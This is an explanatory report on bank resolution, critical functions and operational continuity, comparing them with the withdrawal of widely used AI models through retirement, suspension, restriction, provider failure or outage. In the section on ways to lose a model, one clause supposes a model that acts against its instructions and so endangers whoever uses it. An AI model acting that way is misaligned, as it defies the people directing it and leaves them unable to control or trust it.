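# Critical Functions and Operational Continuity When Widely Used AI Models Are Withdrawn

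## What is a critical function, and what does it mean to withdraw an AI model?

In bank resolution, a public authority manages a bank's failure outside ordinary insolvency so that vital services continue. Governments developed it after spending enormous sums in the 2007–09 financial crisis to rescue banks they did not dare to close. Regulators call the services that resolution keeps going "critical functions", and payments are the clearest example. Each function depends on computer systems, staff and contracts, and much of the planning concerns how to keep those working while the bank's owners lose their money.

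A comparable problem arises with widely used AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and a growing amount of office software. Companies and public bodies build a model into their work and then lose access to it, sometimes with months to prepare and sometimes without warning, because somebody has decided that the model is dangerous.

### Why a large bank cannot simply go bankrupt

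A company that cannot pay its debts normally enters insolvency. An administrator takes stock of what it owns, sells it or reorganises the business, and shares out the proceeds. According to *The Bank of England's approach to resolution* (Bank of England, 2023), this procedure serves the interests of the firm, its creditors and its employees. That is enough when a furniture maker fails, because its customers can buy tables elsewhere.

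If a bank closes, its customers lose immediate access to their deposits and cannot make payments, so the people they would have paid go without the money, including people who never dealt with the bank. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, describes these effects in *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013). Unless the law prevents it, a company that provides the bank's computer services may also cancel its contract when the bank fails, which stops even the healthy parts of the business.

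The usual example of a disorderly failure is Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank whose holding company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014), count 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts (agreements whose value depends on the price of something else). Lehman's managers did not seriously consider bankruptcy until a few days before the filing, partly because they believed that planning for it would bring it about. By one estimate, the abruptness of the filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value. Fleming and Sarkar also report a contrary view that the estate lost little on its derivatives because trading partners had at first overstated their claims. People also disagree about how far the filing caused the market turmoil that followed. According to the Federal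 Reserve Bank of Cleveland, part of the US central bank, Lehman is cited as evidence both by people who think bankruptcy law can handle such firms and by people who think it cannot.

In 2008 the alternative to this kind of bankruptcy was a rescue with public money. The UK government put in £137 billion, by the Bank of England's count, which protected the investors who had profited from the banks as well as everyone who just needed to pay a bill.

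### The function and the firm

Resolution is a way to handle a financial firm's failure that protects people with bills to pay but not investors. Under the international standard, the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014), first adopted in 2011, vital services continue, shareholders and unsecured creditors absorb the losses, and firms that are no longer viable leave the market in an orderly way. In *Planning to fail*, Smith (2026), writing as the Bank of England's head of resolution, states that the purpose is to preserve a firm's critical functions, not to prevent its failure.

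The Bank of England plans one of three responses to a bank's failure. For the largest banks it would use a "bail-in", cancelling the shares, writing down debts and making the lenders who took those losses the new owners, so that the bank has enough capital to keep operating while it reorganises. It would sell a medium-sized bank, or place it in a temporary "bridge bank" under the Bank's control until a buyer appears. A small bank can go into a modified insolvency in which the deposit-protection scheme pays customers first. *Who we are and what we do* reports that the Bank has plans for around 400 firms, and that for the large majority, which are small, the plan is insolvency.

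When the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023, the Bank of England transferred the lender's shares to HSBC and wiped out other investments that counted towards its capital. Customers kept a working bank, and the company survived under a new owner. Resolution can therefore preserve the company as well as the function. The authority does not protect the investors' stake, and the company may disappear or carry on, depending on which serves the function better.

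The FSB defines a critical function as a service that a bank provides to outsiders and whose sudden stop would probably do them material harm, spread problems to others or undermine confidence in the market. A service does not qualify if customers can replace it quickly and at little cost, however many people use it. Regulators use the term "substitutability" for how far, and how fast, another supplier can take over at acceptable quality. Profitability does not affect whether a function is critical. The EU Single Resolution Board's *Guidance on the Critical Functions Report* uses a separate term, "core business lines", for the activities that earn a bank its money. The two can overlap, but a lucrative business may matter little to the economy.

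A critical shared service is a supporting activity, in-house or outsourced, without which a critical function cannot continue. In the FSB's examples, a marketing department that serves the whole bank is not critical because payments continue without it. Building maintenance may be necessary, but it is not critical if another contractor can easily take over. Information technology usually is critical. *Impact of Digitalisation on Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, defines operational continuity as the ability of a failing institution to keep such services going for as long as its critical functions or their orderly closure require.

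For example, an employer tells its bank to pay 300 staff on payday, and the bank does so with a payment system that runs on a contractor's servers. Making the payment is the critical function, because the employer is outside the bank and the money has to arrive on time. The contractor's servers are the critical shared service. If the payment fails, the staff can miss their rent, even though they may bank elsewhere and know nothing of the bank or the contractor.

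Something close to this happened in the United States in the same week of March 2023. Rippling, which sells payroll software, handled about $2 billion of wages a month from accounts at Silicon Valley Bank (Fortune, 2023). When the accounts froze, its clients could not pay their employees. Rippling moved new payments to JPMorgan Chase almost at once, but wages already being processed by the failed bank were stuck, as Axios reported in *Startups fear delayed payrolls amid Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* (2023). Rippling (2023) told clients that it had advanced its own money and promised that everyone due to be paid on Friday 10 March would have their pay by noon, Pacific time, on Monday. The substitute bank could quickly take over new payments but not those in progress, which were covered because Rippling had spare cash.

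The FSB warns customers not to rely more on a function just because a regulator has designated it critical. The designation is meant to help authorities plan, and it does not guarantee anyone against loss.

### From weights to end user

An AI model also reaches people through a chain of companies. Suppose a customer of an online shop types a question into the shop's chat window. The application behind the window, which a software firm may have built, adds instructions and some facts about the shop's products. It then sends the text through a programming interface (API), a fixed format that lets one program request work from another over the internet. The request goes to a data centre, which may belong to the company that made the model or to a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Processors there run the model's weights, the very large set of numbers, learned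 in training, that determine what the model produces. The reply returns by the same route, perhaps through a filter, to the chat window.

The company that develops a model or offers access to it is the provider. The shop is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model in its own product, service or work, and the customer is the end user. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives a similar chatbot example, in which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it and a third builds the application. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a longer chain, in which a hiring tool relies on a program that predicts the quality of candidates, which relies on a text extractor, which relies on software for reading scanned pages. The job applicant uses none of these programs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls such people "recipients", because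 they experience what the AI does without having had any part in producing it.

Whoever holds a model's weights controls access to it. Most commercial providers keep the weights private and answer requests through an interface, so they can end everyone's use of a model by no longer answering. Some organisations publish complete models instead; *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI as examples. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw the copies that already exist. This is reassuring for a business that fears losing its supplier, but much less so if the model turns out to be dangerous.

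No participant sees or controls the whole chain. A provider that switches off a model may not know that a clinic's appointment system depends on it, and the clinic may have bought the system without asking which model it uses. Bank regulators face this problem too, because a bank's contractors have subcontractors, who have subcontractors of their own.

In resolution terms, an AI model usually supports a function, as a contractor's servers support payroll. The function is what the deployer does for outsiders, such as answering patients, paying benefits, or keeping a warehouse supplied. Whether the model is critical depends on that function and on how easily something else could do the model's part. The distinction is less clear for a chatbot that the public uses directly, because the provider itself serves the outsiders.

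### Five ways to lose a model

Withdrawal means any ending or restriction of access to a model that users have come to rely on. The model may be retired, suspended, or restricted to some users, the provider may go out of business, or a technical outage may cut off access temporarily. These events may look the same to a deployer when they happen, because requests stop getting useful answers. They differ in whether the model itself is the problem, and therefore in whether it can safely be turned back on.

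| How access ends | Warning | Is the model itself dangerous? | Can the same model do the work again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | Yes, from the provider | Normally not | Rarely, though mostly for commercial reasons |
| Suspension | Little or none | Yes, or someone with authority thinks so | Only if the suspension ends |
| Restriction to some users | Varies | In certain hands | Yes, for those who keep access |
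| Provider's business failure | Often little | No | Yes, if someone takes the model over |
| Technical outage | None | No | Yes, after the repair |

A retirement is a planned withdrawal that the provider announces in advance, usually to make way for a newer model. It resembles deprecation in software libraries, where maintainers mark an old part as "deprecated" to ask programmers to stop using it. Earlier research found that Java developers largely ignored such notices, often without harm because the old code kept running, whereas a retired model stops responding. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that some of the resulting failures were silent because the program caught the error and displayed it as though the model had written it. The losses can also be non-technical. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) focuses on Keep4o, a campaign by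 users of OpenAI's GPT-4o to keep the model available.

A suspension is a sudden withdrawal, ordered or voluntary, that may be reversed. The reason for it is the model's danger, which may be only an allegation at the time. In June 2026, a US government order led the developer Anthropic to switch off its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Deployers have to act as if the allegation were true, whether or not it is, because the model is off.

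Restricting a model to some users makes sense when the danger depends on who is using it. A model that can help a skilled intruder break into computer networks may also be useful to the people who defend them. Restriction helps little when a model acts against its instructions, because it is then a hazard whoever uses it. Restriction also requires a way to sort users quickly. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the June order, which covered only foreign nationals, did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

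A provider can also go out of business while its models still work properly. This case is closest to a bank failure, and the tools for handling bank failures fit it fairly well. A buyer could take over the weights, hosting contracts and staff, and customers might notice only a new name on the invoice. Without a buyer, the service closes. The shutdown of the chatbot Soulmate AI is a small precedent for closing a whole service, whatever the reason for it. Banks (2024) found that some of its users regarded the shutdown as the disappearance of a piece of software and others as a death.

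An outage is a fault in the servers or the network, and it ends when the fault is repaired. Technical staff are more likely to have prepared for an outage than for any other interruption, for example by arranging to reach the same model through a second cloud host. A second host could also help if the first went bankrupt, but it does not help with a suspension, because an order to stop using the model applies there too.

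When a bank fails, the problem is its finances. Its payment software generally works as well as it did the day before, so the authority can keep it running for a new owner. A dangerous model is different because the model itself has to stop, and changing its owner doesn't make it safe. Another model, simpler software or people have to take over its work, and the replacement has to be ready in time.

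## How do regulators decide that a function is critical?

Regulators consider a bank's function critical if losing it would cause serious harm before other suppliers could take it over, and if that harm would reach well beyond a few of the bank's customers. The FSB published the standard method in 2013, and the EU has since written most of it into law. Authorities do the analysis while the bank is still healthy, because they rarely have more than a few days once it starts to fail.

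### The three steps of the FSB test

The FSB begins with an impact assessment, in which the authority supposes that the bank suddenly stops providing one function and works out who would be harmed. It asks how many customers use the function and of what kind, which parts of their business would stop, how quickly they would be harmed, and whether they could anticipate the bank's distress and act in time. It then looks at the customers' own customers and suppliers, and at other markets that depend on the function. If stopping the function would badly hurt a few trading partners but nobody else, it is generally not critical, even if the sums are large.

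Harm can also reach people who have no dealings with the bank. Suppose one bank does much of the trading in a certain type of bond and then stops. The bonds become hard to sell and their price falls, so a pension fund that holds them loses money even if it never traded with that bank. The FSB counts this as a reason to treat the bank's trading as critical, provided many investors are heavily exposed to the same market.

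A function whose loss would have a severe impact may still not be critical, because another supplier may be able to step in. The FSB's supply-side analysis starts from the expectation that a market will normally replace a failed supplier quickly, then looks for reasons why this might not happen. There may be few suppliers, or newcomers may need a licence, costly infrastructure or specially trained staff. The product may be so customised that each client needs weeks to move. Rivals must also want the business and be financially sound. If they resemble the failing bank, the same problems may be hurting them, so an estimate of how easily the bank can be replaced that holds when it fails alone may be far too optimistic in a general crisis.

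Authorities can use the same analysis to make a function less critical in advance. They can encourage new suppliers to enter the market, or promote standard products and compatible systems so that customers can switch suppliers more easily. Customers can also protect themselves, such as by keeping a second account elsewhere, but the FSB recognises that the cost of preparing for an unlikely event may be unacceptably high.

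In the firm-specific test, the authority then judges whether this bank matters enough in providing the function. It looks at the bank's share of the whole market and of particular regions or customer groups, and at whether its volume of business would hamper crisis measures. It also works out what chain of events would stop the function. For example, an exchange might end a troubled bank's membership, leaving its clients unable to trade even though the bank's computers still worked. Finally, the authority considers whether the failure would lead people to doubt other banks. Because the answers differ from bank to bank, a function that is critical at one may not be critical at another.

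The FSB describes criticality as a spectrum. Functions at one end are so basic that a resolution plan has to preserve them in every scenario, with a fallback in case the preferred plan fails.

### The five kinds of banking function

The FSB sorts banking functions into five kinds, using some technical terms. Clearing is working out what each party to a set of transactions owes, settlement is the final transfer of the money or securities, and custody is keeping securities safe for a client. Wholesale funding is borrowing and lending between financial firms.

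| Kind of function | What makes it more critical | What makes it less critical | A question the authority asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Current accounts; money due for repayment soon | Long-term savings; large investors who spread their money | Could other banks open this many accounts at once? |
| Lending and loan servicing | Short-term credit; small firms with a single bank | Standard loans; large firms with many lenders | Do other lenders know this kind of borrower? |
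| Payments, clearing, custody and settlement | A large market share; unusual technical connections | Standard formats; another route to the same service | Which payments could wait, and for how long? |
| Wholesale funding | A large, closely connected lender in a major market | Some markets in smaller currencies | Could borrowers find new money before they ran short? |
| Capital markets and investment | Few dealers offering prices; services sold as a bundle | Heavily traded securities; new issues that another bank can handle | How fast can clients move their accounts? |

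Whether a function is critical depends largely on how soon its loss would harm customers. A company that pays its suppliers from an overdraft may be in trouble within days of its lender failing, whereas one that has already received a ten-year loan is not immediately worse off. Similarly, accepting new deposits is seldom critical because savers can usually take new money to another bank, but people need the money already in their current accounts.

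Passing on knowledge about a customer to a new provider also takes time. A small business often has one bank, and other lenders may have little financial information about it. A new lender can more easily judge a household with a standard credit score. In payments, the equivalent obstacle is technical. Professional customers who connect to their bank through a complex, non-standard interface need longer to move than those who use a common format.

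Authorities can adapt the five kinds, adding functions that matter in their own country and leaving out those that do not. The 2013 guidance covers only banks, but the FSB's *Identification Of Critical Functions Of Insurers* (2023) describes how Australia, China, France and the Netherlands have applied the idea to insurers.

### The EU definition and the time allowed for substitution

The EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014 defines critical functions as activities whose end would probably disrupt services essential to the real economy, or financial stability, in at least one member state. The disruption must be due to the bank's size, market share, connections, complexity or cross-border business, "with particular regard to the substitutability" of the activities. *Critical Functions*, in which the Single Resolution Board explains its approach, quotes the definition in full.

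The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/778* (2016) turns this into a test with the same two conditions as the FSB's definition. The function must serve outsiders, and its sudden stop would probably do serious harm to them or to the wider market. That harm must result from the importance of both the function and the bank's role in providing it. The UK kept the test after it left the EU. The UK version, *Criteria Relating to the Determination of Critical Functions and Core Business Lines*, repeats both conditions, and *Common Provisions* attaches them to the definition of critical functions in the Banking Act 2009.

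Under the regulation, a substitute must be able to take over within a reasonable time. The authority considers how many other suppliers there are, whether they have the capacity and incentive to take on the work, and how long the move would take for them and for the customers. A service that continues in a much worse form still counts as disrupted, unless the change is orderly.

The law gives no figure for a "reasonable" time, but the SRB gave figures in its guidance for the reports that banks filed in 2017. Each bank estimated in its report how long the market would need to absorb its functions in a crisis. The estimate had to include the time competitors would need for legal and technical steps and the time customers would need to move.

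| Function | Low difficulty | Medium-low | Medium-high | High difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits, lending, capital markets | Under 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | 1 to 6 months | Over 6 months |
| Wholesale funding | Up to 1 day | 1 day to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Payments, cash, clearing, settlement, custody | Up to 1 day | 1 to 2 days | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 week |

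A ten-day delay is a serious problem for a payments provider but a modest one for a lender. Time is one of the SRB's five measures of substitutability. The others are market share, legal barriers, the organisation and equipment a newcomer would need, and the number of competitors who could take over. Fewer than five competitors gets the worst rating, and twenty or more gets the best.

The bank then gives each function one overall rating for impact and one for difficulty of substitution, both from low to high. The SRB combines the two ratings on a grid. A function rated high on both is "critical". A function with low impact is at most "rather not critical", however hard it is to replace. Several combinations in the middle are "uncertain", and the authority's experts decide those cases.

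The SRB disagrees with the FSB about deposit insurance, which repays customers of a failed bank up to a limit. The FSB accepts that a credible scheme can make deposit-taking less critical, especially if it pays out fast. The SRB disregards such schemes, because a customer who receives a payout still has no account. Both positions are reasonable, but they define the function differently. Insurance helps a great deal if people mainly need their money back, but they need another bank if they need somewhere to keep it and receive their wages.

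### A worked example

Suppose a region has one million payment accounts, and its banks can together open accounts for 50,000 customers of a failed rival each month, or 5% of the region's total. One bank holds 350,000 accounts (35%), and another holds 30,000 (3%).

If the large bank closed, its customers would need 350,000 ÷ 50,000 = 7 months to find new accounts. The small bank's customers would need 30,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

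The large bank is roughly twelve times as big as the small one, but its closure does about 136 times as much harm because more customers are waiting and they wait longer on average. When customers move at a steady rate, the average wait is half the total time. The large bank's customers therefore wait three and a half months on average, for a total of 1,225,000 account-months without a working account. The small bank's customers wait about nine days on average, for a total of 9,000 account-months. Doubling a bank's market share would quadruple the total.

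On the SRB's scale for deposits, a substitution time of seven months is in the worst category and 18 days is medium-low. For payments, both banks are in the worst category, because even 18 days is well over a week and long enough for some customers' rent to fall due. The small bank's payments function is still not classed as critical, because its closure would affect relatively few people and so gets a low impact rating.

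The seven-month estimate for the large bank is optimistic because it assumes that rivals can open 50,000 accounts a month whichever bank has failed. The rivals of a bank with 35% of the market have fewer customers between them, 650,000 rather than 970,000. If their capacity is smaller in the same proportion, they can open only about 33,500 accounts a month, and the move takes more than ten months. A general banking crisis that halved the original capacity would lengthen the move from seven months to fourteen for the large bank, and from 18 days to 36 for the small one.

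The result can also depend on how large an area counts as the market. The SRB normally uses the whole country. If the region has a tenth of the country's accounts, the large bank has only 3.5% of the national market. The SRB makes rare exceptions, but it still requires evidence that trouble in the region would spread to the whole country. By that standard, a bank might have no critical functions even if its customers would need seven months to replace it.

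A reform that came into force on 10 May 2026 partly addresses this. According to the European Parliament's *Early intervention measures, conditions for resolution and funding of resolution action (BRRD3)*, authorities should now consider disruption to the regional economy as well as the national one when they decide whether resolving a bank is in the public interest. Member states have until 11 May 2028 to put the directive into national law. According to the law firm Ashurst, the reform also reverses the default, so that resolution is preferred unless insolvency would work better. Whether a bank has critical functions is only one part of the public interest decision, so a regional bank may now qualify for resolution on other grounds.

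### Critical operations in the United States

American law uses the term "critical operations". Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks must file plans, often called living wills, for their own orderly failure. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which receive the plans, define critical operations as those whose failure or discontinuance would threaten the financial stability of the United States. The term also includes the services and support behind an operation, which the Financial Stability Board (FSB) classifies separately as critical shared services.

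The definition has no separate condition about substitutes, although an operation that competitors could take over within hours would hardly threaten national stability. The threshold is high enough that an authority might find no critical operations at a bank that dominated payments in one state, even if its closure would leave customers without service for weeks.

### Impact tolerances for firms that are not failing

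A financially sound bank can also stop serving its customers because of a cyberattack, a botched software upgrade or the loss of a supplier. The UK has separate rules for such disruptions, which apply to banks, insurers, payment firms and others. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which looks after customers and markets, brought the rules into force in March 2022. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could keep disruption within the limits they had set for themselves.

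Each firm begins by identifying its "important business services". These are services to outside users that, if disrupted, could cause customers intolerable harm, threaten the firm's soundness or endanger the financial system. The FCA uses "intolerable harm" to mean harm from which customers cannot easily recover. An hour without a banking app is an inconvenience, but a missed house purchase may be impossible to put right. Firms also consider whether their customers could get the service elsewhere.

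For each such service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it has decided is tolerable. The tolerance always includes a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number of customers affected or the value of delayed payments. Firms under both regulators sometimes need two tolerances for the same service, because customers can suffer intolerable harm long before the firm is in danger.

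The firm then identifies the people, processes, technology, premises and information that the service relies on, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" circumstances. The regulators want it to assume that the disruption has already happened, not argue about how unlikely it is. Suppose a bank decides that customers could bear 24 hours without outgoing payments, but a test shows that rebuilding the payment system after an attack would take three days. The bank has to close the gap, perhaps with a second system or a manual process for the most urgent payments. It should not extend the tolerance to three days to match what it can manage, because the tolerance is meant to reflect what customers can bear.

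These rules cover many services that the resolution test leaves out. The bank with 3% of the region's accounts probably has no critical functions, since its closure would hardly disturb the wider economy, but its payments are very likely an important business service because its 30,000 customers need them. A company that loses access to an AI model is in a similar position to a bank whose payment system has failed. Each is sound but has to carry on without something it relied on.

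### Weak points in the method

In the EU, banks first assess which of their own functions are critical. The authority then reviews their assessments and makes the final decision because, according to the European Commission, it can see the financial system as a whole. Banks have an interest in the decision because it affects what changes the authority can demand before a bank fails and how it would handle the failure. The FSB notes that firms may also regard their profitable activities as the critical ones.

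Even a conscientious bank has trouble estimating substitution time, because it does not know how much spare capacity its competitors have. The SRB suggests that the bank estimate how long it would take to absorb part of another bank's business, and use that as a guide. The SRB then compares the estimates of banks in the same market, which should reveal outliers but would not reveal an error that all the banks share, such as assuming that staff who open a few hundred accounts a week could open several thousand.

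The result also depends heavily on judgement. The SRB chose not to set thresholds or weight its criteria, citing authorities' limited experience and the variety of European banking markets. Five of the sixteen squares in its grid are marked "uncertain". Its indicators also omit whether rivals are willing to take on the customers, because this is hard to measure. The regulation lists willingness among the criteria, and a rival can't act as a substitute without it.

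There is still a good argument for judgement, because a fixed threshold, say 10% of the market, would treat a bank whose customers could move in a day the same as one whose customers would need a year. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/808* (2026), which accompanies the new directive, acknowledges that authorities have seldom used the resolution framework and have not always exercised their broad discretion over the public interest as the law intended. Countries have typically dealt with failures of smaller and medium-sized banks through national measures, which still use taxpayers' money. This criticism concerns the wider decision to resolve a bank, so it does not prove that authorities misjudge individual functions, but both decisions involve the same kind of discretion.

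Finally, a function's criticality can change between reports, for example because a competitor leaves the market or a new payment standard makes switching easier. The SRB collected its reports once a year, using figures for 31 December. The 2017 reports were due on 28 April, when the figures were already four months old, and by the time the next reports were due, on 30 April 2018, they were sixteen months old. Authorities can ask for new data at any time, and the SRB expects them to reassess a bank's functions when the bank gets into trouble, concentrating on the borderline cases. But they would have to do this during the crisis, when rivals' spare capacity may be shrinking quickly.

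## How do shared services keep running when a bank fails?

Once an authority has decided that a bank's payments are critical, it has to keep them going over the weekend of the failure and for months afterwards, even though the bank may be losing the staff and suppliers behind them. When the Financial Stability Board first reviewed how easily the world's largest banks could be resolved, it found that many lacked adequate arrangements for keeping these supporting services going. The Board's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024) contains the guidance it published in 2016 and an added note on digital services.

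The FSB wrote the guidance mainly for services that a contract can describe, such as IT and transaction processing. A contract can't do much to ensure that a treasury department makes good decisions about risk.

### Three ways to supply a service

A bank can run a service itself, buy it from a sister company or hire an outside contractor, and large banks usually combine these.

When a division of the bank runs the IT, the authority that takes charge of the failed bank also controls the IT. Problems arise if the authority wants to sell part of the business, such as the branches. The buyer needs the computers too, but they stay with the seller, and there may be no document describing the service or its price because the bank never had to buy it from anyone. Foreign subsidiaries that use the same computers may not know whether they will keep the service.

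A group can put its shared services into a separate company, which employs the staff, owns the equipment and charges the group's banks a fee under written agreements. The authority can then see which bank receives which services, and it can sell one of the banks without breaking up the computer department. But the service company may not be a regulated firm, so the authority may have no power over it, especially if it is abroad. The company also depends on fees from a group that is failing.

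An outside contractor tends to have the most formal contract, and it has other customers, so the bank's failure is unlikely to ruin it. But the resolution authority may have little or no power over the contractor, which may have a right to end the contract or change its terms once the bank enters resolution. The FSB considers this risk low if the contractor can be reasonably confident of being paid.

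The FSB does not recommend one arrangement over the others, because each can work if the bank designs it well. Lehman Brothers, for example, had a service company in London, but its shared services still broke down when the bank failed.

### How Lehman's shared services came apart

Lehman Brothers Limited, Lehman's UK service company, employed most of the bank's UK staff, held the leases on many of its buildings and ran its computers. Administrators from the accounting firm PwC took over the UK companies, and PwC's *Joint Administrators' progress report* (2009) describes the service company's first six months in administration.

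Lehman's service company had the staff and the contracts but almost no cash, because the parent company in New York managed nearly all the group's money. At about 12.30 am on 15 September 2008, the parent told the UK companies that it would make no more payments for them. Wages were due on 17 September and large rents about a week later. Lehman's main European trading company had the same problem. According to PwC's *Joint Administrators' Proposals for Achieving the Purpose of Administration* (2008), all of its banking facilities stopped working, and the administrators had to borrow $100 million for salaries and other essential costs.

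The computers were harder to sort out, because Lehman ran its IT as one global system, with 29 data centres and 26,500 servers, and paid little attention to which company owned what. The UK companies relied on more than 2,000 applications, some of them running in New York. PwC found that it was unclear who owned the core applications, and that the data needed to close Lehman's trades was mixed with other companies' data in several countries. Where New York controlled a system, the London administrators struggled to isolate their own data and sometimes could not. Even the system that controlled access to the London headquarters had been running from the United States.

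Selling the healthy parts of the business saved jobs but created new dependencies. About 2,400 employees went to the Japanese bank Nomura, and the London administrators then needed Nomura to supply applications and support. The American parent was worse off after the British bank Barclays bought its US brokerage business. Lehman Brothers Holdings' *The State of the Estate* (2009), a presentation to the bankruptcy court, lists the loss of operational support and all accounting systems, and the lack of an asset inventory, among the problems of the first days. Four months later the parent had only partly restored its accounting systems and still needed Barclays' systems to report on time.

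In January 2009 the London administrators learned that the network connecting the UK and US systems would be split. More than 110 people worked on the separation, which took four weekends of testing and was completed in late February with little disruption. By then the administrators had cut the list of applications they considered critical to 120 and identified the 60 IT staff they needed out of 720. They needed only a small part of the old system to wind down the business, but they had to work out which part after the failure, while people were leaving and suppliers were starting legal proceedings.

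PwC's administrators told creditors that suppliers had not interrupted any critical services to the service company, but this is their own account, and they had already stopped most of Lehman's trading. Keeping records available for a wind-down is easier than keeping a high-street bank's payments running for millions of customers, so Lehman is better evidence of how tangled shared services can become than of how well they can be kept going. According to PwC's *Other Notices*, the administration of the European trading company lasted 17 years and ended after a court hearing on 8 October 2025. IT was only one of fourteen strands of work the administrators set out in 2008.

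### What banks prepare in advance

Banks keep a list that connects each critical function to the services it needs, and each service to the company, people, equipment and contracts behind it. Without this information, an authority may close or sell something a critical function needs. The Single Resolution Board's *Operational Guidance on Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2025) suggests arranging services in levels, for example from finance, to treasury, to the daily management of cash. The bank then tests each service much as it tests its functions, except that a replacement can count even if the bank would not normally choose it.

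**Contracts.** The SRB expects banks to have "resolution-resilient" contracts, which bar suppliers from ending, suspending or changing a service because of the resolution or the reorganisation that follows. The bank or the authority can transfer the service to a new owner, and the supplier must help with the move and, where necessary, continue on the same terms for a reasonable period, such as 24 months. A group's own service company should do the same for any business the group sells. These protections apply only while the bank keeps meeting its main obligations, above all payment.

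EU law already gives authorities such powers over contracts governed by the law of a member state. For these contracts, the bank normally only has to show that the supplier knows about the powers, but it needs explicit clauses to cover the reorganisation after a bail-in. Contracts governed by other countries' law always need explicit clauses, because a foreign court might not enforce an EU authority's order.

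A supplier that cannot end its contract might still raise its price when the bank has no alternative. The FSB expects prices not to change just because a bank enters resolution, and expects charges within a group to resemble what unrelated companies would pay. Realistic internal prices also show whether a service company could survive on its own, and give a buyer terms to sign. Lehman's administrators had to write a cost-sharing agreement after the failure, and the service company then invoiced other group companies for more than £168 million in the first six months.

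Lehman's service company could not pay its staff once its parent stopped sending cash. The SRB now expects unregulated service companies within a group to have quick access to liquid assets worth at least half their annual fixed overheads, kept separate from the rest of the group's assets. These assets help cover wages and rent, which stay the same even though customers within the group may pay late or use less of the service.

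Some outside contractors refuse resolution-resilient terms. The bank can then move the service elsewhere or bring it in-house. If it can do neither, it may have to set aside at least six months of the contract's cost, and in return it asks the contractor to commit formally to continuing for that period. Six months of funding is short compared with 24 months of service, so the bank will need income or new funding well before the second year.

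**Access to systems and data.** If one company in a group owns the software and another runs it, the second can lose access if the first fails. The FSB suggests that the company providing the service may need to own or lease the equipment. The SRB added this to its guidance in January 2025 for cases where the bank cannot ensure access another way.

**Staff.** The people who know how to run an old payment system can usually find other jobs, and they have reason to look when their bank is failing. Banks identify the roles they could not quickly fill, plan retention bonuses to keep people for perhaps a year, and train successors. The SRB does not expect employment contracts to lengthen notice periods automatically in resolution, because some countries' laws may forbid it and it could hinder reorganising the staff. Retention bonuses may also be restricted, because EU rules limit variable pay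 at banks without a sound capital base, which a failing bank is likely to lack.

After a sale, the buyer or the seller usually needs something the other now has. Under a transitional service agreement, one provides it to the other for a fixed period at an agreed price, while the customer builds or buys a replacement. Lehman's administrators negotiated several of these agreements during the crisis, and had to start planning new systems almost immediately because the agreements had end dates. Banks now document their in-house services in enough detail to draft such an agreement quickly. The agreements can be expensive. In Computerworld's *Lehman administrators make history in solemn system shutdown*, PwC put the saving from bringing services back from Nomura and Barclays at £15 million a year.

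These preparations have drawbacks while the bank is healthy. For example, the FSB notes that separate computer systems for each region make a bank easier to break up, but they are less efficient than one integrated system and can add operational risks.

### Subcontractors and data held abroad

When the FSB reviewed its guidance in 2023, it decided that the principles still held but had become harder to apply as banks moved from equipment they owned to software and cloud services. These services often rely on subcontractors with which the bank has no contract. The FSB expects banks to identify the subcontractors they know to be essential to a critical shared service. It does not expect a list of every company in the chain, which would be impractical and soon out of date.

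A few large suppliers dominate some of these services, so a bank may have little leverage when it asks for resolution-resilient terms. Technical features specific to one supplier can also make leaving slow and costly. The FSB accepts that banks cannot always leave a supplier quickly without undue cost or risk, and asks them to pay particular attention to the services where they can't.

A bank may also be unable to get its customer records in time, even if the software is still running. The records may sit on machines shared by many firms, in a country where neither the bank nor its authority is based. The FSB wants contracts to secure this access, but it does not try to solve the difficulty of enforcing a contract under foreign law against a company that no financial authority supervises.

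The Single Resolution Board (SRB) revised its guidance in January 2025 to take account of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risks. *SRB updates its operational guidance on OCIR* (2025) presents the changes as clarifications of an unchanged approach. Most of the expectations already applied, but some start with the 2026 planning cycle. These include mapping the services that suppliers provide to one another, covering the technology companies that EU authorities list as critical, and including the risks of digitalisation in the bank's assessment.

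Banks also have to show that the preparations work. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *SRB operational guidance on resolvability testing for banks* (2025), the SRB published guidance on multi-year testing programmes in September 2025. An exercise might reveal, for example, that a bank's catalogue of contracts is complete but staff cannot open it at the weekend.

### From a wage payment to a cloud contract

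Suppose an EU bank pays wages for several thousand employers. The SRB's list of what a bank should record about each contract is detailed enough to trace this function to the machines it runs on.

| Link in the chain | In this example | How the bank's failure could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical function | Paying wages from employers' accounts | The links below stop working |
| Critical shared service | Processing the payment files overnight | Nobody has recorded that wages depend on it |
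| Service company | A sister company that also serves the group's trading arm | It runs out of cash when the group stops paying fees |
| Staff | Eleven engineers employed by the trading arm | They leave with the trading arm when it is sold |
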